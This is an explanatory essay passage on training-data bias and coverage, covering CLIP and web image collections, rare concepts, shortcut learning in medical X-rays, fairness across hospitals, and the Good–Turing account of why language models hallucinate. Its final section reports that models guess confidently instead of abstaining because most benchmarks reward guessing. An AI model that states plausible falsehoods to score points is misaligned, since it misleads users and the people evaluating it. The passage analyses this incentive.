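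*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (Qu and Xie, 2025) cites CLIP's strong accuracy on ObjectNet as a sign that a large and varied training set may be enough for robust recognition. This result is a serious point in favour of scale because ObjectNet was designed to be hard for networks that rely on how people typically photograph objects for the web, and CLIP was trained only on web data.

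The newer collections can still be told apart. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the dataset-guessing test with three of them: YFCC (Flickr photographs), CC (captioned pictures from the wider internet) and DataComp (pictures from a general web crawl). A modern network correctly named the source of 84.7% of unseen pictures, where chance would give 33.3%. Twenty machine learning researchers, who could browse the training pictures for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. They mentioned people and scenery in YFCC, and products on white backgrounds in DataComp.

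The network might have picked up something trivial, such as how each collection compresses its files. Liu and He therefore blurred the pictures, added noise, or shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels, and retrained the network each time. Its accuracy was 68.4% even on the tiny pictures. To check that it was not just memorising, they also split YFCC at random into three fake datasets. The network could memorise which dataset each picture belonged to as long as there were not too many pictures, but it did no better than chance on new ones, as expected with a random split.

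If any two of the three real collections were random samples of the same population, no classifier could be expected to exceed 66.7% accuracy, because even one that always recognised the third would have to guess between the other two. The network scored well above that, so at most one of the collections can be a fair sample of the world's pictures, and quite likely none is. A very large collection can still be unrepresentative, as the Facebook vaccination survey was.

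This does not tell us how much harm the differences do, because a collection with many weddings and one with many product shots may both contain enough chairs. Liu and He trained networks without labels on each of six collections and measured how well each network's training objective carried over to the others. Each network did best on test pictures from the collection it was trained on. But the best network on average was trained on an equal mixture of all six. Since the total number of pictures was the same, the improvement came from variety.

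### Ten times the pictures for each step

CLIP's "zero-shot" results may depend heavily on its training pictures already including most of the things people test it on. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) compiled 4,029 concepts from 27 standard tests and counted how often each appeared in five training collections of between 3 million and 400 million pictures. They counted a concept only when the caption mentioned it and a tagging program also found it in the picture. They then compared the counts with the performance of 34 models, ten of the CLIP type and 24 that generate pictures from text.

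In all of their comparisons, performance rose in a roughly straight line with the *logarithm* of a concept's frequency. To see what this implies, suppose that a model's accuracy on a concept with *n* training pictures is 10 + 10 × log₁₀ *n* per cent. (The slope is invented, and real slopes differ between models and tests.)

| Training pictures of the concept | Accuracy | Pictures added for the last ten points |
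|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | – |
| 1,000 | 40% | 900 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 9,000 |
| 100,000 | 60% | 90,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 70% | 900,000 |

A concept that appears in one picture in a million appears in 400 pictures in a collection of 400 million, and the model gets it right 36% of the time. With the same mix of concepts, the collection would have to grow to 40 billion pictures for accuracy on that concept to reach 56%.

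Over two thirds of the concepts that Udandarao and colleagues counted were almost negligibly rare compared with the size of the collections. Like facts in text, these concepts have a long tail, meaning that many kinds of instance each occur rarely but together make up a notable share of the data. The same concepts also tend to be rare in different collections, as the correlations between their concept frequencies ranged from 0.63 to 0.97. Merging the collections would therefore leave many of these concepts rare.

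The relation compares different concepts, though, and rare ones may be difficult for reasons other than rarity. A worm snake, for example, is harder to tell from other snakes than a dog is from a chair. Udandarao and colleagues ruled out one alternative explanation, that models do well on common concepts because the training data contains near-copies of the test pictures. They removed the 50 million pictures most similar to the test pictures from a collection of 200 million, and models trained on the rest were less accurate but showed the same relation. So did models trained only on artificial pictures with a deliberately different mix of concepts.

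They then built a test, called *Let It Wag!*, from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog, the worm snake and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP-type models they tried did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points. But among the larger models, each additional point on ImageNet came with about 1.58 more points on the rare concepts, so the gap narrowed as the models improved. This is the study's best evidence that scale also helps with rare things.

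### Showing rare things more often

In *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training*, published in July 2026, Liang, Liu and colleagues changed the mix of training pictures directly. They used an existing vision model to sort about 130 million pictures into clusters of similar ones, such as beaches, tennis matches and dogs. Some clusters had over a million pictures and others fewer than a thousand. In each round of training, they drew a number of pictures from each cluster proportional to *c*^α, where *c* is the cluster's size.

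With α = 1 this is ordinary random sampling, and with α = 0 every cluster contributes equally. They chose α = 0.2, so a cluster of a million pictures supplies about four times as many as a cluster of a thousand, instead of a thousand times as many. Pictures from the small cluster repeat.

Accuracy on *Let It Wag!* rose from 36.2% with random sampling in each round to 46.5%, and accuracy on ImageNet rose from 66.2% to 69.2%. Both networks saw the same number of pictures during training, and the improved one had no new photographs. Much of the difficulty with rare concepts therefore came from their small share of the training rather than a lack of pictures. In shorter runs, giving all clusters equal shares worked almost as well as α = 0.2, while giving big clusters more than their natural share (α = 2) resulted in only 5.1% accuracy on the rare concepts.

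Balancing faces often cost some accuracy on the larger group, so it may seem surprising that ImageNet scores went up here. But extra examples help a rare kind more than a common one, as in the two-group model for faces, and here there were many rare kinds to help. In the invented example above, the 900,000 pictures that add the last ten points to one concept could add ten points to each of a thousand concepts that start with 100. (Repeats are probably worth less than new pictures, so the real bargain is not quite that good.)

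Even the rebalanced network scored 23 points lower on the rare concepts than on ImageNet. It was also small, and Liang and colleagues trained it on eight processors. The leading vision-language models of 2026 are far bigger, so 46.5% is not evidence of a limit on what they can recognise.

### 236 million pairs

Rebalancing requires someone, or some program, to sort the pictures into kinds. This becomes hopeless for combinations. Qu and Xie extracted the words that appear more than 10,000 times in the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million pictures, and found 21,718 of them. The number of pairs is

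21,718 × 21,717 / 2 = 235,824,903,

or about 236 million, and there are about 1.7 trillion sets of three. A caption with ten of these words contains 45 pairs, so the collection has billions of pairs in total, but most of them are the same familiar ones over and over. A collection can have plenty of chairs and plenty of glaciers and hardly any chairs on glaciers.

Small, carefully labelled datasets have such gaps too. In *Coverage-Aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts*, Ahammed, Cui and colleagues (2026) examined a standard set of bird photographs, each labelled with its species and visible attributes. They found no training example for 53.9% of the possible pairs of species and attribute. Many of these pairs, such as a crow with pink wings, presumably don't exist in nature, but someone who has only the photographs cannot tell an impossible pair from one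 that nobody happened to photograph. Evening out the number of pictures per species left the pattern of missing pairs largely unchanged.

Qu and Xie wanted to know whether unusual company makes a familiar object harder to recognise. Simply counting pairs would not answer this, because a pair can be rare merely because one of its members is. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words appear together with how often they would if they were independent:

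PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [ *p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) × *p*(*b*)) ].

Suppose a million captions include "chair" 10,000 times, "table" 20,000 times and "glacier" 500 times. "Chair" and "table" would appear together in 200 captions by chance. If they actually appear together in 4,000, the ratio is 20 and the PMI, with natural logarithms, is 3.0. "Chair" and "glacier" would appear together in five captions by chance. If they actually appear together in one, the ratio is 0.2 and the PMI is −1.6.

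Qu and Xie chose 200,000 pairs of words in which one word named an ImageNet object. A language model wrote a caption for each pair and an image generator drew it, producing pictures such as a marksman with a blueberry muffin balanced on his rifle. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M then had to name the ImageNet object. Its accuracy was 14 percentage points lower on the 5% of pictures whose word pairs had the lowest pointwise mutual information (PMI) than on the 5% with the highest, and the correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97. A correlation that high has to describe averages over many pictures, because each individual answer is either right or wrong, so PMI is a much weaker guide to whether CLIP will recognise the object in a particular picture.

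Larger models barely narrowed the gap, which was 14.8 points for the smallest of four CLIP models trained on the same collection and 13.4 for the largest. LLaVA, which connects CLIP's image encoder to a language model to answer questions about images, also had a gap. On open-ended questions about photographs, its accuracy was 15 points lower when the words in the question and answer rarely occur together. A version built on OpenAI's CLIP, whose training images are secret, had a gap of 13 points when Qu and Xie used word counts from the public LAION-400M collection. OpenAI's collection therefore probably lacks much the same combinations as LAION-400M.

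These experiments tested the effect of model size, not collection size, so they don't show whether ten times as many captions would do more. A larger collection with the same mix of images would add thousands of chairs at tables for every chair on a glacier.

The test may be flawed because the image generator also learned from web pictures and may draw strange combinations badly. Qu and Xie therefore also tested CLIP on real ImageNet photographs, with a small picture of a second object pasted somewhere into each. The pasted object covered at most a tenth of the picture, but CLIP's accuracy was still 10 points lower when the two objects were unlikely to appear together than when they were likely to.

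They then fine-tuned CLIP on photographs edited in this way, and the gap on new edited photographs fell from 10 points to 1. On the generated pictures, the link between PMI and accuracy was almost the same as after fine-tuning on ordinary photographs. Qu and Xie suggest that the two tests may measure different weaknesses. The network may also have mostly learned to ignore small pasted objects, which would not help with a picture where both objects are part of the scene, such as a muffin on a rifle.

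## Medical images and rules that hold only where the data came from

Photos of chairs come from millions of homes, but a medical dataset often comes from only a few hospitals, and differences between those hospitals may correlate with a disease. Suppose an engineer collects X-rays from two hospitals to train a model to detect pneumonia, which appears on an X-ray as a shadow on the lung. Every patient from hospital A has pneumonia, and no patient from hospital B does.

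| Patients | Shadow on the lung | Pneumonia | Rule 1: a shadow means pneumonia | Rule 2: hospital A means pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the data, hospital A | Yes | Yes | Right | Right |
| In the data, hospital B | No | No | Right | Right |
| Unseen, hospital A | No | No | Right | Wrong |
| Unseen, hospital B | Yes | Yes | Right | Wrong |

Both rules fit the data perfectly. Like the test for small black dogs, the second rule would pass on held-out X-rays from the same collection. The rules give different answers only for healthy patients at hospital A and ill patients at hospital B, and the data contains neither. The model may learn whichever pattern is easier to detect, and a hospital's label in the corner of the image can be easier to detect than a faint shadow.

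### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied real hospitals that came close to this neat division. Their 158,323 chest X-rays came from Mount Sinai Hospital, a network of hospitals in Indiana and the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 1.2% of the NIH X-rays and 1.0% of the Indiana X-rays.

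They scored their networks by AUC, the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on NIH | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
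| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The first two networks each did worse at the other's hospital. Within each hospital, the third network was no better than the one trained there alone. Its AUC of 0.931 on the combined test set was far higher than either of theirs because that set also compared patients between hospitals. About 92% of the pneumonia cases in the combined set came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other X-rays came from the NIH. A program that used only the hospital to predict pneumonia would have an AUC of 0.86, the average of those two percentages.

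A network can recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. One that Zech and colleagues trained for this purpose correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH's X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. Technicians place a metal token in the corner of the picture, and its appearance varies between hospitals, but hiding the token would not have stopped the network from recognising the hospital. When the researchers divided each NIH X-ray into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence. Training on X-rays from a single hospital doesn't avoid the problem. Pneumonia was more common on Mount Sinai's wards than in its emergency department, and the two used portable scanners from different manufacturers. A network told their X-rays apart without a single error.

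Zech and colleagues tested whether networks use this information to detect pneumonia. They assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When 99% of the cases came from Mount Sinai, the AUC was 0.899 at those hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana.

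The rise to 0.899 is strong evidence that the network used the hospital as a shortcut. The fall in Indiana is less certain, because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia and the margins of error overlap. In the first experiment, the network trained on both hospitals had the highest score in Indiana. The shortcut greatly inflated its score on the combined test set, but there is no sign that pooling the data made it worse elsewhere. Zech and colleagues acknowledge that their labels for Mount Sinai counted a radiologist's mention of possible pneumonia as a case, so part of the difference between the hospitals was in what counted as pneumonia.

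### Chest drains and other signs of treatment

Some shortcuts work in every hospital. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, and doctors usually treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is much easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a network with an AUC of 0.87 for pneumothorax. It scored 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without one, so it was more likely to miss untreated patients, whose lives may be at risk. Four fifths of the test cases had a drain, so the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated.

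Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term hidden stratification for a label that covers several subtypes nobody has marked separately, so that a good average can conceal failure on one of them. A shortcut need not be involved. A network for hip fractures caught 98.1% of them overall, but 91.1% of fractures in one uncommon location and 90.0% of subtle ones. (There were only 38 subtle fractures, so that last figure rests on about four misses.)

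*Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) lists similar cues, including the ink circles that doctors draw around suspicious moles, the rulers they lay beside them, and blur in brain scans of people with Parkinson's disease, who may have trouble lying still. Such cues don't have to be visible to people. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* describes a Dartmouth Health experiment in which networks predicted from knee X-rays whether patients often ate refried beans (AUC 0.63) or drank beer (AUC 0.73). Knees show neither, so the networks must have relied on something else that happened to be correlated with diet.

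Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to look for a subtype on which a model fails. Doctors can list the subtypes in advance and label them in the test set, but this finds only the subtypes they thought of. A radiologist can look for a pattern in the model's mistakes, which is how the drains were found. Or a program can sort the cases into clusters and compare error rates. This worked well on the pneumothorax cases, where 84% of the cases in the low-error cluster had a drain, compared with 17% in the high-error one. On a collection of bone and joint X-rays, it found nothing useful. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that clustering can fail because it usually relies on the network's own internal features, which training makes less sensitive to small differences in how a machine took the picture, even when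 those differences cause errors.

### Identical training, different models

In the example with two hospitals, both rules fit the data equally well, so chance may decide which one a network learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. Such models may still behave differently on data from elsewhere. The problem in Zech's pooled data was different, because the shortcut raised the held-out score and a well-trained network would therefore tend to learn it.

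D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies differed only in the random numbers that started the last stage of training. The researchers then gave the copies a stress test, which is a set of cases chosen to probe something the held-out set does not. This one used photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. The copies' AUCs varied more on these photographs than on the held-out set. The stress test had only 287 photographs, but the small number was unlikely to account for the extra variation (*p* = 0.007).

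Ten copies of a skin-disease classifier gave weaker evidence. Their accuracy varied more on some skin types than it did overall, but D'Amour and colleagues checked several types, and the variation was hard to explain by chance for only one (*p* = 0.03). The clearest numbers come from fifty copies of an ImageNet classifier, which labels ordinary photographs. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on the usual test images and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions, where accuracy averaged 20%.

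The finding is a problem for anyone who tests one copy of a model and deploys a retrained one. It also gives engineers an easy way to improve performance on the new camera. If they have some labelled photographs from that camera, they can train several copies and keep the one that does best on them, without losing any held-out accuracy.

### Skin disease on darker skin

Most public collections of skin images show mainly light skin. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, which pools the results of earlier studies, reports that the AUC of diagnostic models is 0.07 lower on darker skin and attributes the gap to imbalance in the training data.

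Two other results support that explanation. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports that Daneshjou and colleagues tested models on a varied set of images with laboratory-confirmed diagnoses. The models did worse on darker skin and on uncommon diseases, and further training on suitable images narrowed the gap. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* reports that an algorithm trained mainly on East Asian skin did poorly on white Americans, which would be unexpected if dark skin were simply harder to read.

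But the collections differ in more than skin tone. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* also reports that the best algorithm in a 2019 competition fell from 82.0% accuracy, averaged over diagnoses, on familiar images to 58.8% on a set closer to the variety of a real clinic. It did especially badly on diagnoses absent from its training data. Across studies, models did best in specialist clinics and worst on smartphone pictures. If the pictures of light and dark skin come from different places, any of these differences can affect a comparison between the two groups.

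Researchers often cannot check skin type because few images are labeled for it. In one survey of datasets, only 2.1% of the images had such a label. The usual label is the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which *Gender Shades* also used. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* notes that this scale was never meant as a general scale of skin tone, and that researchers have questioned how consistently people apply it.

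### Fairness at one hospital and at the next

Engineers who have the labels may be able to close the gap between groups at one hospital. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) investigated whether it stays closed elsewhere. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston, for several diagnoses and with several training methods, and tested them on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. For most diagnoses, they measured the gap as the difference between groups in how often a network missed the disease. With ordinary training, the miss rates for an enlarged heart differed by about 20 percentage points between patients under 40 and those over 80.

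Two methods closed that gap in Boston with little loss of overall performance. GroupDRO gives the most weight during training to whichever group the network currently does worst on. DANN adds a second network that predicts the patient's group from the first network's internal features, and trains the first to produce features from which the group can't be predicted.

A network's overall AUC in Boston predicted its AUC elsewhere well, but its fairness gap in Boston did not reliably predict the gap elsewhere. Yang and colleagues examined 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a trait such as age or race. In five, networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the correlation was weakly positive. But for the combination of fluid around the lungs and age, the correlation was 0.98.

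In one of their examples, a network trained in California wrongly cleared ill men and ill women at almost the same rate there. In Boston, the rate rose by 0.8 points for men and 3.9 for women, a new gap that nobody could have predicted from the Californian figures alone.

Yang and colleagues found that choosing networks whose internal features revealed the least about patients' age, sex or race gave smaller gaps at other hospitals, on average, than choosing networks for their small gap in Boston.

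### External validation since 2025

External validation, which means testing a model on data from an institution that supplied none of its training data, is still uncommon in some fields. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found it in only 18.8% of studies. Models in those studies typically performed worse on the outside data, and groups with strong methods may have been more likely to run these tests. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reports losses of up to 24% in specificity, the share of healthy patients whom a model correctly clears. Sensitivity, the share of ill patients it catches, stayed above 85% in most of the outside tests.

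Other results are much better. In *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification*, networks trained on X-rays from Boston had AUCs only 0.9 to 2.7 points lower on two outside collections than in the corresponding internal tests. In Zech's study, the networks trained at one hospital lost 2.5 to 8.5 points. Newer forms of pre-training may not explain the difference, since one of the two smallest drops came from a network pre-trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

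Specificity can also fall a lot when AUC falls only a little, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a new scanner raises every patient's score by the same amount, the order stays the same, but more healthy patients exceed a fixed threshold, which lowers specificity. Similarly, in face recognition, more pairs of strangers exceed a fixed threshold in some groups than in others.

Even foundation models, which learn from huge numbers of mostly unlabelled images before anyone adapts them to a task, can perform differently from one hospital to another. When outside partners tested the radiology models in *nnFoundation* (2026), the results varied more between datasets and institutions than they had on the developers' own benchmark.

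The best evidence comes from pathology, the study of tissue under the microscope. Laboratories cut, stain and scan their samples in slightly different ways. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, tested 20 foundation models on tissue from 34 medical centres and found that all of them encoded these differences. This happens because the models are trained without labels to capture any difference between images, whether it comes from the tissue or the scanner. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the study, reports that the hospital could be identified from the models' features with 88–98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier built on such features labelled a clearly malignant patch of tissue as normal with high confidence, because the patch came from a hospital that it associated with healthy samples.

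More training data seems to help. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites an earlier version of the same study, which reported a correlation of 0.69 between the amount of training data and a robustness index. The index measures how far a model's features follow biology rather than the medical centre. The models scored between 0.463 and 0.877, and none was fully robust.

### Adding hospitals

The obvious remedy is to collect data from more hospitals. In the two-hospital example, new data helps if it includes healthy patients from hospital A or ill patients from hospital B, because the two rules give different predictions for these patients. More X-rays of the kind already in the data would not help distinguish the rules.

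Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, tried the remedy on four public collections of chest X-rays. They trained networks on one hospital's data, with and without a second hospital's, and tested them on patients from both. They divided the test patients into four groups, the ill and the healthy at each hospital, and recorded the accuracy for the group where it was lowest. Adding the second hospital's data lowered this accuracy in 47 of 108 cases (43%), even though the test included patients from that hospital. When they kept the total number of X-rays constant, adding the data lowered it in 51% of cases.

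In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose for patients whom the hospital shortcut would classify correctly and fell for the others, as expected if the network had learned the shortcut. Extra data nearly always helped with diagnosing an enlarged heart, which is fairly easy to see, but seldom helped with pneumonia. Part of the harm may simply come from training on fewer cases of the disease, which may make a network less likely to diagnose it in anyone. The harm was more common when the added hospital had few cases.

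An engineer who knows the source and diagnosis of every image can discard some until the disease is equally common in each hospital's data. In Zech's experiment, this removed the difference between scores on images from the training hospitals and scores on images from other hospitals. In Compton's, it often helped, but training on the balanced data sometimes gave a lower worst-group accuracy than training on data from a single hospital.

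### Training for the worst-off group

GroupDRO and similar methods require a group label for each training image. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that medical records often lack these labels, and that the labels they do contain may not describe the groups on which a model fails. Hospitals usually record age and sex, but nobody had recorded which pneumothorax patients had a drain, so a radiologist had to label them by hand. Yang's results show that even with the right labels, an improvement for the worst-off group at one hospital may not carry over to another.

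### Predicting from causes

Pneumonia casts a shadow on the lung in every hospital, but the share of patients who have pneumonia differs between hospitals. D'Amour and colleagues describe, but do not test, several methods that try to exploit this by training on data from several hospitals and keeping only the relations that hold in all of them. These methods work only if the hospitals differ in the right respects. They would reject the hospital's label as a clue but could keep the chest drain, which goes with a pneumothorax everywhere. To rule out the drain, someone has to know that it is inserted after the diagnosis.

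Researchers have more often tried to remove the unwanted information directly. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes a pathology model in which this kind of training removed most of the hospital signal, reducing the AUC for guessing the hospital from 0.948 to 0.579. According to the review, the training may also remove useful medical information. For example, sex affects breast cancer risk, and Yang and colleagues would not want a model to ignore it.

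So far, making pathology models more robust seems to sacrifice little performance. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports that extra training raised the average robustness index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87 and improved their performance on other tasks. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports similar success with every model tested, with scores converging at about 0.9. Both methods target differences in staining and scanning that were already known.

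### Testing where the model will work

Local testing can be done without a theory of what went wrong, but it requires cases with reliable diagnoses, which are slow to collect for rare diseases. If 1% of X-rays show pneumonia, as in Indiana, a hospital needs about 4,000 X-rays to obtain 40 cases. A model that catches 36 of the 40 has an estimated sensitivity of 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 77% to 96%. Separate estimates for men and women, or for each skin type, would be even less precise. Yang and colleagues also recommend continuous monitoring, because patients and equipment change after the first test.

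The choice of local cases matters as much as their number. If a hospital tests a pneumothorax model on its old records, many of the patients will already have had a drain, and the model will look better than it is. The test should use X-rays taken before treatment, since an emergency department would want the model's help with those.

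## Facts that appear once in a language model's training text

In the cases so far, researchers needed information from outside a dataset, such as the CDC's count or X-rays from another hospital, to find out what it lacked. But they can estimate how much a sample lacks, though not what, from the sample itself. If many of the things in it appear only once, the next draw will quite likely be something new. A theory of why language models state falsehoods is based on this method.

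### Counting what a sample lacks

The missing mass is the probability that the next random draw is something not in the sample. Alan Turing estimated it as the share of draws that appeared exactly once, a method I. J. Good published in 1953.

Suppose an engineer draws 20 sentences at random from a large collection, and each gives one person's birthday. Einstein's appears six times, Marie Curie's four times, Mozart's three times and Turing's twice, and five other people's appear once each. The Good–Turing estimate is 5/20, or 25%, so about a quarter of further draws should give the birthday of someone who is not among these nine people. (The estimate divides by the number of draws. Five of the nine *people* appear once, which is 56%, but that is a different quantity.)

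This works because, if any one of the 20 sentences is removed, the other 19 lack its fact only if that fact appeared once. Five sentences meet this condition, so 25% of the sentences state a fact that is missing from the rest. This percentage estimates the chance that the next sentence states a new fact after 19 sentences rather than 20, so it is slightly too high on average, by at most 1/*N* for *N* draws.

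A sample of 20 is far too small for a reliable estimate. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, quote a guarantee that holds for any collection, as long as the draws are independent. With probability at least 1 − γ,

|missing mass − share seen once| ≤ 1/*N* + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/*N*).

For 95% confidence (γ = 0.05), the margin is 5.1 percentage points for 10,000 draws and 0.5 points for a million. If 2,500 of 10,000 sentences give a birthday that appears nowhere else in the sample, the missing mass is between about 20% and 30%. For 20 draws the margin is over 100 points, so the guarantee doesn't rule out any value.

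The guarantee applies only to new draws from the same source. A huge sample of furniture catalogues might contain hardly anything that appears only once and still show no chair with a coat on it. Builders of language datasets also try to remove duplicate documents, which can leave a repeated fact appearing only once.

### Birthdays and spelling

In May 2025, Adam Kalai's team asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available language model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

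Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, distinguish arbitrary facts from systematic ones, which follow a rule. Birthdays are arbitrary, so learning a million other people's birthdays doesn't help a model predict Kalai's. Any of the 365 dates is still about as likely as before. But a model can work out that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen that pair, because comparing numbers is systematic and the same rule applies to the pairs it did see.

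A model may not learn a rule even when one exists, as in the example of the small black dogs. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Language models process text in chunks, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, which makes it harder to count letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled out the word and found the single D, but no such reasoning could have produced Kalai's birthday.

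Arbitrary facts are easy to learn if they come up often enough. Language models rarely get a country's capital wrong, although no rule lets them derive "Canberra" from "Australia". They make more errors on facts in the long tail, which appear only rarely, such as a date of death in a single obituary or a remark in the minutes of a town meeting. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of long-tailed data, the share of items that appear exactly once stays about the same as the dataset grows.

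### Why a good predictor states falsehoods

Kalai and Vempala argue that good prediction itself leads a base model, which is a language model trained only to predict text, to make false statements. Their example is a sentence about someone who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard can usefully suggest "sandwich" after "tuna" because people often write that. But if a program uses the same probabilities to write whole sentences about who ate what and where, nearly all of them will be false.

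The argument depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. A calibrated language model produces each kind of statement about as often as its source does. In the birthday example, about 25% of further sentences from the collection would give a birthday missing from the sample, so about 25% of a calibrated model's sentences should do the same. But nothing in the training data shows which dates are right, and for each person, 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. Almost all of these birthdays will therefore be false, even if every sentence in the training data was true.

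### From classifying to generating

Kalai and colleagues extended this argument in 2025 to cover questions and the answer "I don't know". They showed that producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them.

Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the model's source and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test. Let |*E*| be the number of possible errors and |*V*| the number of valid statements. The model's verdict is "valid" if it would produce the statement with a probability above 1/|*E*|, and "error" otherwise. Then

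generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ,

where δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model and its source produce statements above the threshold.

The model can fail this test by accepting a false statement or by rejecting a true one. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model produces an accepted one with a probability above 1/|*E*|, so it adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the classification error. If the model rejects a true statement, it gives that statement very little probability. A calibrated model still has to produce statements below the threshold as often as its source does. The few true ones among them can account for only a small part of that probability (at most |*V*|/|*E*|), so the rest goes to false statements.

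If 20% of the birthdays the source would supply are missing from the training data, the model can still classify the other 80% perfectly by memorising them. It can do no better than chance on the missing 20%, so it misclassifies half of them, or 10% of the total. Doubling that gives a generation error of 20%. The share of facts seen exactly once estimates the share that is missing. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

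"At least 20%" is a rounded statement of the theorem, which subtracts several corrections. One of them, (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, is large unless there are a great many training examples. For a perfectly calibrated model and 20% of facts seen once, the theorem gives these minimum error rates, with 99% confidence:

| Training examples | Guaranteed minimum error |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 18.0% |
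| 10 billion | 19.3% |

The 20% figure is invented, so these are not predictions for any real model. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated procedure that memorises every fact it sees and guesses evenly among the possible answers for the rest. With 100 million examples, its error would be at most about 20.1%, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum error from the same assumptions.

### Assumptions behind the bound

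The theorem assumes error-free training data, questions that come from the same source as the training examples, and only one way to write each fact. Relaxing these assumptions would probably add errors. The theorem depends more on its assumptions that the correct answer to each question is random and unrelated to all the others, and that each question has many wrong answers. If a question has only one possible wrong answer, the corrections exceed 100 points, so this version of the bound guarantees nothing.

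The bound also fails to explain one of the best-known kinds of hallucination, invented references to books and articles. Authors advertise their work, so a typical title appears on personal web pages, in CVs and in several indexes. Few titles should therefore appear only once, and the theory gives no statistical reason for a model to get them wrong. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as a possible cause, because a model has to store many things besides titles. If they are right, letting the model consult a database would help, even one built entirely from its own training data.

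### Models that abstain

A model that answers every question with "I don't know" never states a falsehood. A more useful program could also avoid falsehoods by answering from a fixed list of facts, using a calculator for sums, and abstaining on everything else. The bound does not rule out these programs because they are badly calibrated. In the example above, the source states a missing birthday 20% of the time. A model that repeats the birthdays it has seen and abstains on the rest never states a missing one, so δ is 20 points and the guaranteed minimum falls to zero.

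Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, not for all language models as is commonly claimed. Further training can teach a model to abstain, though it makes the model somewhat less calibrated. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before such training and less so afterwards.

Finished models still guess, which Kalai and colleagues blame on the way people grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that has never seen someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point if it guesses and no chance if it abstains. Of ten popular tests the team checked in 2025, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave some, but under its scoring guide, "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer with factual errors. The team argues that developers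 select for guessing because they use such scores to choose between models and training methods.

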